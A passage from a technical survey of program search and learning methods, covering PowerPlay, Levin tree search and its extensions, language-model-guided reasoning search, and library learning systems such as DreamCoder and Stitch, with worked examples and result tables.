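Schmidhuber, Viktor Zhumatiy and Matteo Gagliolo next applied OOPS to simulated robots in their 2004 conference paper, "Bias-Optimal Incremental Learning of Control Sequences for Virtual Robots". While the work was under way, Schmidhuber described its aim as planning good movements in a realistic physics simulation.

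Robot tasks involve a trade-off between computing and moving that the Hanoi tasks lack. Some instructions only compute and are fast, while others, such as stretching an arm until it touches an obstacle, take a long time. Both count towards a program's running time. If stretching the arm takes as long as a million steps of computation, a program that does it once needs about a million times the time limit of an equally likely program that finds the answer in one step. The search therefore tries programs that compute a lot before many of those that move the robot.

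### PowerPlay: a system that invents its own tasks

OOPS depends on someone to choose its tasks and their order. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that makes this choice itself. It searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to its current problem solver, and accepts the first pair that passes three tests:

- The old solver can't solve the new task.
- The changed solver can.
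- The changed solver can still solve all earlier tasks.

The new task may also be to solve an earlier one faster or with a smaller program. After accepting a pair, the system searches for the next.

In the version based on OOPS, each candidate program has three parts. The first writes down a task, the second changes a copy of the solver, and the third tries to show that the change passes the tests. All three must run within the candidate's share of the time, so the search favours tasks that are easy to invent, solve and check.

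This rule makes progress quick but short-sighted. One drawback Schmidhuber listed is that many easy tasks may keep the system from learning hard ones, at least for a while. He expected the system to run out of easy tasks eventually, because a solver of limited size has to reuse its parts, and a solver that generalises can already do many tasks it has never tried. He also advised against releasing a general version on the internet, where its behaviour would be hard to predict and could conflict with what people want.

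*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the idea on neural networks. In the first experiment, a network divided the points of a square into two classes. Each new task was to give some point the opposite of its current label while keeping the labels from all earlier tasks. About half of the search time went to simplifying the network. The boundary between the classes was straight at first and became more curved as the tasks accumulated.

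In the second experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small window across a photograph of Lugano. Each task gave the network a set of input numbers and required it to stop in a particular internal state. In eight hours on a PC, the system completed 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills with up to 27 steps, and the other 273 made the network simpler or more efficient.

Learning a new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average, although the search tried changing from one to 15 at a time. A typical task used about 600 connections. The system has to retest only the earlier tasks that depend on a changed connection, so it can check small changes faster and tends to select them. The search for a new skill therefore need not slow down in proportion to the number of old ones.

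The count of 67 skills is a poor measure of how useful they were. The search looked for inputs on which the network did not stop in time, changed a few connections until it did, and stored whatever internal state the network had reached as the goal. Nobody had asked for any of these results, and the system was almost certain to find more of them.

Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the skills helped with tasks set by people. They hoped that a system with this practice would learn such tasks faster, as children seem to after years of play. Schmidhuber had already pointed out that this can't hold for every task, since someone can always design one for which the self-made skills are useless or even slow the search.

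## Levin tree search: a learned policy in place of a fixed prior

OOPS lets a program change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. Levin tree search (LTS) looks for a sequence of moves that solves a problem, such as a puzzle, rather than for a program. It uses a policy, which is a rule, usually learned, that assigns a probability to each possible next move.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search (LTS). LTS searches a tree whose root is the problem's starting position and whose branches are moves. The depth d(n) of a node n is the number of moves that lead to it, and its path probability π(n) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives those moves. Of the nodes waiting to be visited, LTS always picks the one with the lowest d(n)/π(n). Levin search orders programs by t(p)/P(p), so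 LTS replaces the running time t(p) with depth and the prior P(p) with path probability.

Small differences in the policy can greatly change the number of visits LTS needs. If a policy gives every correct move a probability of 90%, a 40-move solution has a path probability of about 1.5%, and LTS finds it within about 2,700 visits. At 80% per move, the upper bound rises to about 300,000 visits. If the policy gives four moves equal probability in each position, the bound is about 5 × 10^25 visits.

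Ordering nodes by probability alone could fail. Suppose the first move is left or right, each with probability 1/2. Left leads into an endless corridor with only one move at each step, so every node in it keeps a probability of 1/2. A solution two moves away on the right has a probability of 1/4, so the search would follow the corridor forever. Under d(n)/π(n), the corridor nodes have values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the solution has a value of 8, so LTS reaches it after at most four steps into the corridor.

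### The bound on visits

LTS visits at most 1 + d(n*)/π(n*) nodes up to and including a solution n*. In the following example, the moves are L and R, and the only solution is RRR. For the first move, the policy gives L a probability of 60% and R 40%. If the first move is L, L and R are equally likely from then on. If it is R, each further R has a probability of 90%.

| Visit | Moves so far | Depth d | Path probability π | d/π |
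|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | L | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | R | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | RR | 2 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| 5 | LL | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | LR | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 | RRR | 3 | 0.324 | 9.3 |

The bound is 1 + 9.3, so LTS makes at most ten visits, and here it needs seven. A depth-first search limited to three moves that tries the likelier move first would start with L, search everything below it, and reach RRR on its 11th visit.

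To prove the bound, let c be the solution's cost, d(n*)/π(n*). A node's cost is never lower than its parent's, because a further move increases the depth and can't raise the probability. The nodes with cost at most c therefore form a tree, and LTS visits only these nodes before it reaches the solution. Every node in this tree lies on the path to some leaf (a node where the tree ends), so the number of nodes below the root is at most the sum of the leaves' depths. Each leaf's cost is at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. No leaf's path is the beginning of another's, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, as in a prefix-free code. The depths therefore add up to at most c.

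In the example, the leaves are LL, LR and RRR. Their depths add up to 7, although there are only six nodes below the root, because L is on the paths to both LL and LR.

LTS keeps the waiting nodes in a queue sorted by cost, so it doesn't need Levin search's doubling time limits. But storing the queue makes its memory use grow with every visit. If the policy depends only on the current position, LTS can skip a node when an earlier path has reached the same position with at least the same probability.

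### A narrower class of problems

Levin search works on any problem with a checker. LTS also needs to be given the moves available in each position, and every move must have a predictable result. This excludes games against an opponent and problems that involve chance, although Orseau and colleagues expected the method to extend to problems where the probabilities are known.

LTS also has a narrower guarantee. Levin search's bound applies relative to every program that solves the problem, whereas the LTS bound depends on the policy. With a poor policy, the number of nodes LTS visits can grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

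A path also has to list every move, whereas a program can repeat moves in a loop. In Schmidhuber's larger maze, a program with a probability of about one in 3.8 million produced a path of 127 steps. To match that probability, the LTS policy would need to assign about 89% to each correct step.

### Sokoban with a ready-made policy

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck against a wall. Orseau and colleagues tested LTS on 1,000 levels, each with 10 × 10 squares and four boxes. Their policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 3.5 billion steps. When they sampled moves from its probabilities, with one attempt per level, they solved about 65% of levels.

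| Method | Levels solved | Nodes visited | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS, all moves equally likely, at most 100,000 visits per level | 88 | 94.4 million | 19 |
| Best sampling method | 896 | 10.7 million | 51 |
| LTS with the network | 1,000 | 6.6 million | 40 |
| LTS with the network and 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million | 40 |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million | 52 |

LAMA is a general planning program that uses estimates of the distance to the goal. It visited fewer nodes than LTS in total, but only because LTS needed almost four million visits on two very hard levels. On the other 998 levels, LTS needed 2.7 million visits and LAMA 3.1 million. The network had learned only from levels it could solve in a single attempt, so it gave poor guidance on the hardest ones.

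The noise mixes a uniform distribution into the policy with a weight of 1%. If the network gives a necessary move a probability of only 0.01%, the noise raises it to 0.26% and reduces the search needed to find the solution by a factor of 26. On a 40-move path where the network gives every move a probability of 100%, the noise increases the search needed by only about 35%.

LTS can also split the total probability equally between the learned policy and a uniform policy. The bound is then at most twice that of the better policy alone.

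Sampling, which draws whole sequences of moves from the policy, did worse than LTS on Sokoban but can be exponentially faster when a problem has many solutions. Suppose half of all 30-move sequences in a binary tree are solutions and the policy makes all moves equally likely. LTS visits more than a billion nodes before reaching a solution, while sampling 30-move sequences takes about two attempts, or 60 moves.

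### Learning from its own solutions

The 2018 network never learned from the solutions that LTS found. In 2021, Orseau and Lelis put LTS into a training loop called Bootstrap, which other researchers had developed for learning distance estimates:

1. Run LTS on every training problem, with a limit on the number of visits.
2. Train the policy on the solutions found.
3. Search again with the new policy, and raise the limit if progress is too slow.

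Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss. Orseau and Lelis used the bound as the loss, summing d(n*)/π(n*) over all solutions found. This sum is an upper limit on the total number of visits LTS needs to find these solutions again, so reducing it lowers the guaranteed maximum search time.

The usual loss for predicting moves adds up −log π(n*) instead, so doubling a solution's probability always reduces it by the same amount. For a ten-move solution, doubling a probability of 1/100 reduces the LTS loss by 500 visits, while doubling a probability of one in a million reduces it by five million. Training with the LTS loss therefore concentrates on the problems that take the most search.

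Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, refined the rule for setting the limit. If a round solves at least 25% more problems than all earlier rounds together, they halve the limit, though never below its initial value. Otherwise they raise it enough to roughly double the total work. Suppose LTS has solved 6,000 of 10,000 problems with 3 million visits and spent the full limit of 2,000 visits on each of the other 4,000, for a total of 11 million. The next limit is 4,750, which brings the total to 22 million if no new problem is solved.

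The loop is a limited form of self-improvement, and the number of problems solved in each round measures its progress. A better policy lets the search solve harder problems within the limit, and their solutions train the next policy. But the search procedure, the loss and the training method stay the same, and people choose the problems. The loop can also stall if the policy solves almost no problems, because it then has very few solutions to learn from.

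Orseau and Lelis also introduced policy-guided heuristic search (PHS*) in 2021. It combines the policy with a heuristic h(n), an estimate of how many moves remain, to predict what the solution below a node will cost. PHS* assumes that the remaining moves will be as likely on average as those so far, which gives a predicted cost of

(d(n) + h(n)) / π(n)^(1 + h(n)/d(n)).

LTS gives the same score, 64, to two nodes at depth 4 that each have probability 1/16. If the heuristic estimates two more moves for one and eight for the other, PHS* scores them 384 and 49,152, and expands the node with the lower score first. PHS* also has a bound on the number of nodes it visits, which depends on the quality of both the policy and the heuristic.

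### Context models: a loss without false valleys

Training a neural network can end at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, even though much better weights exist. If the loss is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues made the loss convex by replacing the network with context models from data compression.

A context is a small pattern, such as "there is a wall to the left", with a learned probability for each move. To get the policy, LTS multiplies each move's probabilities from all contexts that apply in the current position, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the moves are left, right, up and down, and three contexts apply. The first gives left a probability of 1% and the other three moves 33% each. The second does the same for right, and the third for down. The policy then gives "up" a probability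 of 92%, although no context gives it more than 33%, because each of the other moves has a probability of 1% in one context.

The loss is convex because −log π(n*) is convex in the models' parameters, and exponentiating and summing preserve convexity. A program can therefore bound how far the loss is from its minimum during training, and Orseau and colleagues stopped once the loss was provably within a factor of 2 of that minimum. The minimum is defined only for the solutions already found, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that the policy will solve new problems or that the old ones have no easier solutions.

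They compared context models with the 2021 neural networks, using the same 50,000 training problems for each puzzle. They took puzzles about separating colours from the video game The Witness. The 24-puzzle has 24 sliding tiles on a 5 × 5 board.

| Puzzle | Solved, context models | Solved, neural network | Average visits, context models | Average visits, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 100% | 100% | 2,132 | 2,640 |
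| The Witness | 100% | 100% | 103 | 520 |
| 24-puzzle | 100% | 0.9% | 5,667 | 39,006 |

Context models also take much less computation to evaluate. On a single processor, a Sokoban level took 0.12 seconds on average with a context model and 19.5 seconds with the network. However, the networks found slightly shorter solutions in Sokoban and The Witness.

For Rubik's Cube, training began with cubes at most five turns from the solution and raised that limit five turns at a time, much like one of Solomonoff's training sequences. With the resulting policy, LTS solved all 1,000 test cubes, using 498 visits on average. DeepCubeA, an earlier system based on a neural network, needed about 600,000. DeepCubeA's solutions were shorter, averaging 21.5 turns compared with 82 for LTS, because its developers designed it to find nearly shortest solutions.

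The researchers chose the patterns by hand. For the cube, each context describes two of the small cubes that make it up. For the other puzzles, each context describes a rectangle of squares near the player, or near the empty space in the 24-puzzle.

On another type of puzzle from The Witness, a standard search with a learned pruning rule took less time and visited fewer nodes than LTS with a neural network. Stevens, Bulitko and Thue (2023), in *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate*, had a program learn a readable rule for recognising partial paths that can't lead to a solution. They proved that the rule never rejects a path that can, so the search could safely discard every path it rejected. LTS keeps such hopeless paths in its queue even when its policy makes them less likely.

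### Starting a search at every node

Some information appears only during the search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a binary tree with a single solution at depth 100. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes contain a clue, and the solution lies below one of them. The search can recognise a clue only when it reaches that node.

Without clues, any search has to go through up to 2^100 end nodes. LTS hardly benefits from the clues and may still need 2^99 visits, because the probability of every node below a clue includes the tiny probability of the path to that clue as a factor. A simple alternative is to find all the clues first, which takes about 2^51 visits, and then search 50 levels below each. The total is about 1,001 × 2^51, or 2 × 10^18 visits. At a billion visits per second, that takes 71 years, compared with 40 trillion years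 for 2^100 visits.

This plan works only if you know where to expect the clues. Orseau and colleagues designed √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS") to work without that knowledge. In effect, it starts a new LTS at every node it visits and divides the work among these searches. A rule called the rerooter gives each node a rerooting weight, which determines the share of the work that goes to the search starting there.

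√LTS first replaces d(n)/π(n) with a more accurate cost, the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path. In a binary tree with equally likely moves, this sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 at depth 10, which is exactly the number of nodes down to that depth. The older bound is 10,241 visits.

For each waiting node, √LTS calculates such a sum from every ancestor that has a nonzero weight, as if the search had started just below that ancestor. It divides each sum by the ancestor's weight and uses the smallest result as the node's cost. Suppose the root and all clues have weight 1 and all other nodes have weight 0. For a node just below a clue, the sum is about 2^52 from the root but only 2 from the clue, so the node's cost is 2. √LTS therefore expands the nodes below the clue next, and continues there until their costs match those of the nodes waiting elsewhere.

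The guarantee holds for any division of the path to the solution into stages. Let c be the cost of a stage measured from its first node, w the weight of that node, and W the total weight of all nodes visited before the solution. The number of visits is at most the largest value of c × W/w among the stages. In the example, both stages are 50 moves long and have a cost of about 2^51, w is 1, and W is at most 1,001. The limit is therefore again 1,001 × 2^51, even though √LTS is not given the number of clues or their depth.

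If LTS takes time T, √LTS takes O(q × T^(1/q)) in the best case, when the q nodes at which it restarts all lie on the path to the solution and divide it into equally hard stages. With ten such nodes, including the root, a solution at depth 100 takes at most 10 × 2^11 visits (about 20,000) instead of 10^30. Within a single problem, √LTS thus gets the benefit of one of Solomonoff's training sequences.

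Misleading clues reduce the gain. If every clue has too many further clues below it, √LTS is no faster than LTS, and with infinitely many clues of equal weight it may never find the solution. Giving the k-th clue it finds a weight of 1/k prevents this, because the total weight then grows only logarithmically and √LTS is slower than LTS by at most a logarithmic factor. Orseau and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can make much better use of clues in general. In problems like the example, every search needs on average at least a quarter of the visits that the √LTS bound allows.

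### Learning where to restart

The 2024 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and leaves the choice of weights to the user. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to calculate these weights automatically.

- The clustering rerooter groups positions that many moves connect, such as those within one room. A node's weight is 1 divided by the approximate size of its group, so the search favours regions it has only just entered.
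- The heuristic rerooter uses a learned estimate of the remaining distance. A node that seems to be halfway to the goal gets about 150 times the weight of one that seems no closer than the start.
- The hybrid rerooter adds the two weights.

Adding two rerooters' weights together can help more than choosing the better rerooter. Suppose the solution is at depth 30 in a binary tree. One rerooter marks only the node on the solution path at depth 10, and the other marks only the one at depth 20. Either rerooter alone reduces the limit from about two billion visits to four million. Together they divide the path into three stages of ten moves and reduce the limit to about 8,000.

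Tuero and colleagues trained all methods with the Bootstrap loop. The player collects diamonds and keys in BoulderDash and materials for making tools in CraftWorld. The travelling salesman task is to visit all cities on a grid and return to the start. The table gives the average number of visits during training, in millions. PHS* with subgoals is an earlier method in which a neural network generates intermediate positions to aim for.

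| Problem | LTS | PHS* with subgoals | √LTS, clustering | √LTS, heuristic | √LTS, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 1,463 | 94 | 129 | 24 | 28 |
| CraftWorld | 804 | 252 | 479 | 165 | 156 |
| Sokoban | 173 | 127 | 171 | 100 | 95 |
| Travelling salesman | 1,654 | 23 | 68 | 694 | 13 |

The loop with plain LTS stalled on BoulderDash and CraftWorld, solving only 106 and 315 of the 10,000 training problems, respectively, after 278 hours of computing time. The hybrid rerooter was the fastest or close to it on every task, but each of its parts failed on at least one. The heuristic alone needed about 50 times as many visits as the hybrid on the travelling salesman task, probably because it led the search into dead ends. Clustering ran out of time on CraftWorld.

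The rerooters did less well on new Sokoban levels after training. LTS needed 1,914 visits on average, the hybrid 1,736, and the clustering and heuristic rerooters about 2,600 each. Weighted A*, a standard method from 1970 that uses only a distance estimate, needed 1,201. On new travelling salesman problems, PHS* with subgoals needed 46 visits and the hybrid 56.

Clustering works best when narrow passages separate the regions, because entering a new region then usually means progress. The researchers tested this by adding dirt to BoulderDash. The dirt is irrelevant to the task, but it disappears when the player walks over it, which greatly increases the number of possible positions. As the share of dirt rose from 10% to 50%, the boundaries between clusters became less distinct. The clustering rerooter's training grew from 28 million visits to 895 million, and at 50% dirt it solved only 605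 problems. The heuristic rerooter's training grew from 18 million visits to 72 million, but it still solved almost all problems. PHS* with subgoals solved only 11 problems at 30% dirt.

### Reasoning steps as moves

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so it can serve as the policy without further training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies LTS to trees in which each move is a reasoning step written by a model. LTS needs only the probability the model assigned to each step, whereas earlier methods used additional queries to have the model rate it.

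At each node, the model writes up to three different next steps. LTS then continues from the node with the lowest d/π and stops at the first final answer. The bound still holds, but only for the steps that the model wrote. If a necessary step is missing, the search cannot find the solution. The search also has no goal test, so it may stop at a wrong answer. The researchers checked the answers only afterwards, to measure accuracy.

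The experiments used four small models, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen 2 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), drawing logical conclusions from a list of rules (PrOntoQA), and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. The baseline was a depth-first search that follows the best-rated step. Each combination of model and task had a fixed query budget, just large enough for depth-first search to reach an answer to every problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with LTS and then with depth-first search.

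| Task | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 8.9 / 8.9 | 15.5 / 11.1 | 33.3 / 20.0 | 31.1 / 26.7 |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 2.4 / 2.4 | 14.3 / 9.5 | 28.6 / 19.0 | 11.9 / 10.7 |
| Sorting | 5 / 2 | 20 / 15 | 47 / 47 | 26 / 22 |
| PrOntoQA | 18.6 / 15.6 | 27.8 / 18.8 | 70.4 / 49.0 | 21.6 / 12.8 |

With longer Blocksworld problems included, LTS did better in 21 of 28 comparisons and equally well in the other seven. LTS helped little when the model was weak. On Blocksworld problems with 12 steps, the largest Llama model solved 6.5% with LTS and none with depth-first search, while Qwen solved none with either.

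Depth-first search can be more accurate than LTS when the budget is too small for LTS to finish. With the 3-billion-parameter model and a budget of 15 reasoning steps, depth-first search did slightly better on four-step Blocksworld problems. It follows a single line of reasoning, so it reaches an answer sooner.

Pendurkar and Sharon also varied how strongly LTS favours likely steps. When they exaggerated the differences between probabilities, LTS behaved like depth-first search and solved about 8.5% of the four-step problems in 20 seconds. It solved 10.5% to 12% with moderate settings, but only about 2% when the probabilities were nearly equal. They did not train the models on the solutions, so the search did not improve as it solved more problems.

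## Library learning: growing the language from solved tasks

Levin tree search learns which moves to try first from a fixed list, while library learning adds new moves to the list. After solving some tasks, a system looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and turns them into new instructions for later programs. OOPS can also call its frozen programs, but it stores whole solutions, whereas library learning tries to pick out the useful parts.

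### What a new instruction saves and costs

Suppose a language has 20 equally likely instructions, or tokens. Each token takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so a 12-token solution takes 51.9 bits and has a prior of 2^-51.9. Adding five subprograms as new tokens brings the language to 25 tokens of 4.64 bits each. If these subprograms can replace most of the solution's original tokens, the solution may shrink to four tokens, or 18.6 bits. Saving 33.3 bits makes the search about 10^10 times shorter, although the program runs no faster.

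The new tokens also make the old ones less probable. A 12-token solution that uses none of the five subprograms is now 55.7 bits long, so finding it takes about 14.5 times as long as before. The table shows the search times at a million programs per second.

| Solution | Programs of that length | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, original language | 20^12, about 4 × 10^15 | 130 years |
| 4 tokens, with the subprograms | 25^4, about 390,000 | 0.4 seconds |
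| 12 tokens, using none of the subprograms | 25^12, about 6 × 10^16 | 1,900 years |

Adding a thousand subprograms to the language risks a much greater slowdown than adding five. The language then has 1,020 tokens of about ten bits each, so the 12-token solution has to shrink to five tokens or fewer before the search becomes any faster. A solution that uses none of the new subprograms takes about 3 × 10^20 times as long to find as in the original language. A system that stored every program it wrote would soon search too slowly to find anything new.

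### Choosing a library by compression

Most systems decide what to store by minimising a sum of two description lengths:

bits for the library + bits for all the solutions, rewritten using the library.

The first term counts the bits needed to define every stored function, so a function is worth storing only if it saves more bits in the solutions than its definition takes. The second term measures search time, since each bit saved in a solution halves the time needed to find it.

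Suppose a system has ten solutions of 12 tokens each in the 20-token language. If it stores a five-token piece of code, each use of that piece takes one token instead of five.

| What the system stores | Library | Solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 518.6 bits | 518.6 bits |
| A piece that occurs in one solution | 21.6 | 509.5 | 531.1 |
| A piece that occurs in two solutions | 21.6 | 491.9 | 513.5 |
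| A piece that occurs in all ten | 21.6 | 351.4 | 373.0 |
| All ten solutions, whole | 518.6 | 49.1 | 567.7 |

A piece that occurs only once isn't worth storing, and one that occurs twice barely is. Storing all the solutions whole is the worst choice, even though each solution can then be written as a single token. These figures cover only tasks the system has already solved, and later tasks may need different pieces.

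### Exploring and compressing

*Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) presented a simple system of this kind, the EC algorithm. In each round, EC explores by testing a fixed number of the most probable programs on every task. It then compresses the solutions by turning repeated pieces into new instructions, and sets each instruction's probability by how often the solutions use it.

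If EC finds several solutions to a task, it selects the one that shares the most code with its solutions to other tasks, even if that solution is longer. Suppose the tasks are to produce the squares of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A program can compute 4 × 4 directly, or it can build a squaring function and apply it to 4. Dechter and colleagues count four distinct pieces of code in the first program and seven in the second. Each further number adds three pieces with the first method and two with the second. After five numbers the totals are 16 and 15, so EC selects the solutions that use the squaring function.

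The main experiment used 1,000 polynomials as tasks, such as 3x² + 2x + 5, with coefficients from 0 to 9. The language contained only 0, 1, addition, multiplication and four instructions for combining functions. EC learned to solve nearly all of the tasks over 15 rounds of 10,000 programs each. A search through the same total of 150,000 programs in the original language solved 27 tasks.

EC needed some easy tasks to get started. Removing either the constants or the linear functions made no difference, but removing both sharply reduced the number of quadratics it solved. When Dechter and colleagues kept only quadratics whose coefficients were all greater than 1, EC solved none of them, because the first 10,000 programs contained no solutions and so EC had nothing to compress. Solomonoff's training sequences were meant to avoid the same difficulty, but EC identifies the easy tasks in the collection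 automatically.

The loop can also get stuck later. On a set of 272 logical functions with up to three inputs, most of the ten runs stalled after solving about half of them. EC searches mainly among programs that resemble its earlier solutions, so it may never solve tasks that need a different kind of program.

### DreamCoder

A 2018 successor, EC2, added a neural network that predicts which instructions each task's solution will need. Ellis, Morales and colleagues credit EC as EC2's direct inspiration in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) built DreamCoder on EC2 and gave it a better method for finding shared code. DreamCoder repeats three phases, one "awake" and two "asleep".

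In its wake phase, DreamCoder takes a random batch of tasks and tests programs in order of decreasing probability until time runs out. It keeps up to five solutions per task. Unlike Levin search, it ignores running time when ordering programs.

The first sleep phase, abstraction, adds functions to the library. Programs may share useful structure that isn't visible in their current form. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both loop through the list in the same way, but the part that differs sits inside the loop and refers to the current number, so a system can't simply cut it out and leave a gap. DreamCoder rewrites both programs so that the operation on each number becomes a separate function, which the loop receives as an input. The loops are then identical, and DreamCoder can store the loop as a new instruction, which programmers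 know as "map".

Rewriting makes the search for shared code much larger. Even if DreamCoder undoes at most three steps of evaluation, each of these two short programs has about 10^14 equivalent versions. DreamCoder stores them in a graph where versions share their common parts, so a million nodes can represent them all. Building this graph takes minutes, while listing the versions would take centuries. DreamCoder then adds to the library whichever function most improves the compression objective, and repeats until no function improves it.

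DreamCoder's version of the objective gives each function a weight, so frequently used functions take fewer bits than rare ones. It also adds a penalty for each weight, which further discourages a large library.

The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the neural network. Half of its training examples are tasks that DreamCoder has already solved. For the other half, DreamCoder builds random programs from the library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. A typical collection has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a large network, but the supply of invented ones is unlimited. As the library improves, the invented tasks become more like the real ones.

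The network runs once per task and produces a table giving each function's probability, given which function will use its output. This lets it learn to avoid useless combinations, such as adding 0. In one test, 37% of the programs sampled from a simpler network added a 0 somewhere, compared with 2.5% of those sampled from DreamCoder's.

The two sleep phases shorten the search in different ways. If a program has d tokens and there are b likely choices for each, the search tests roughly b^d programs. A library reduces d but increases b, and the network reduces b. In the earlier example, the library cut the search from 20^12 programs to 25^4. If a network could also narrow the 25 choices to five, only 625 programs would remain. The network can also shift probability from the new functions back to the old ones on tasks where the new ones are useless, which would avoid the 14.5-fold slowdown.

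### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks and finding physical laws. For lists, it started with general instructions and a set of about 100 training tasks. It first learned a function that filters a list, used this to find the largest number, used that to find the n-th largest, and used that to sort lists. The sorting program calls five functions, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program needs 32 function calls when written in the original instructions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it that way by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

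For text editing, the system trained on 128 automatically generated tasks, then attempted 108 problems from a 2017 programming contest, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". The *DreamCoder* preprint (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. Given an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the contest's best program, CVC4, with the same resources. CVC4 also had a different handmade library for each problem, while DreamCoder used a single library it had learned.

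Given numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, DreamCoder first learned operations on vectors and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. Its best run solved 93% of the tasks and the average run 84%. EC2 averaged 81%, so the new method of finding shared code made little difference here. It mattered more when the system started with only recursion and a few instructions from the 1959 version of Lisp. DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming tasks with a library of 11 functions, while EC2 built 14 less general ones and failed on the harder tasks. This run took five days on 64 processors, or almost a year of processor time.

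The researchers removed parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Ellis and colleagues give the most detailed figures for EC2, as percentages of new tasks solved.

| Version of EC2 | Lists | Text editing | Fitting curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 94 | 74 | 84 |
| Library but no network | 79 | 43 | 75 |
| No network, and a library of complete subexpressions only | 71 | 30 | 62 |
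| Network but no library | 35 | 33 | 38 |
| New probabilities for the original instructions only | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| No learning | 37 | 4 | 37 |

The library accounts for more of the improvement than the network in all three domains. The method in the fifth row resembles Adaptive Levin Search, which changes the probabilities of instructions but adds no new instructions. It helped with lists but did worse than no learning on text editing. The difference between the second and third rows comes from templates, which have gaps that each program can fill in differently, whereas a complete subexpression is fixed.

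DreamCoder shows the same pattern. It solved nearly all new drawing and tower-building tasks, but no more than 60% without either the library or the network. A variant that stored every solution whole, much as OOPS does, never solved more tasks than DreamCoder.

These results depend on well-chosen tasks. Ellis and colleagues specify that the tasks should range from easy to hard and that the same functions should be useful throughout. Easy list problems, for example, would not prepare the system for hard graph problems.

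### A relative of OOPS

Like OOPS, DreamCoder reuses code from earlier solutions, but the papers document its descent from EC through EC2, not from OOPS. The EC paper cites neither OOPS nor Levin search. The EC2 paper traces the idea of learning to learn programs to Solomonoff and lists OOPS among "other instances of this related idea".

The 2020 preprint on DreamCoder cites Solomonoff, OOPS and Hutter together for early results showing that a minimal language is enough in principle to find a program for any computable problem. The 2021 conference version cites none of them. The preprint therefore acknowledges OOPS as related work, but the papers don't show that DreamCoder was developed from it.

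DreamCoder also has no proved bound on its search time like the one for OOPS. Its objective measures how well the library compresses the solutions found so far.

### Stitch: finding shared code without rewriting

DreamCoder's graph of equivalent programs grows too large when the programs are long. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which compares the programs as written. Stitch starts with an empty template, fills in one gap at a time, and keeps track of where each partial template matches.

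One of their examples has three programs, which contain the following expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The best template is 3 + α × β, where α and β are gaps. It matches once in each of the three programs. A call to the new function replaces the three symbols 3, + and × with one name, which saves two symbols per match, or six in total. The definition takes five symbols, so the net saving is one symbol.

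Stitch can find this template without testing all the others. Filling a gap can only reduce the number of places where a template matches, and no template can save more than all the code at those places. For example, the template "2 + something" matches only 2 + 4 and 2 + 1, which have six symbols between them. A name must remain in each place, so any template of this form saves fewer than six symbols. Once Stitch has found 3 + α × β, it can discard every template of the form "2 + something" without testing it.

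Stitch produced libraries about as good as DreamCoder's, but was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory. It took a few seconds to a few minutes to process sets of a few hundred programs whose average length ranged from 76 to 189 symbols. DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these sets. Because Stitch doesn't rewrite the programs, it can miss shared structure that isn't visible in them as written, but Bowers and colleagues show how to combine it with DreamCoder's rewriting.

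A system can use criteria other than compression to decide which functions to store. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (2023) uses what DreamCoder's network has learned about guiding the search, and it reports faster learning and better results on new tasks than with the original method.

### LILO: names for the functions

DreamCoder can take more than two months of processor time to learn a single domain, much of it spent discovering basic functions that any programmer already knows. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) therefore first uses a language model to write solutions from a description of the task, then runs a DreamCoder-style search as well. Stitch compresses the solutions from both.

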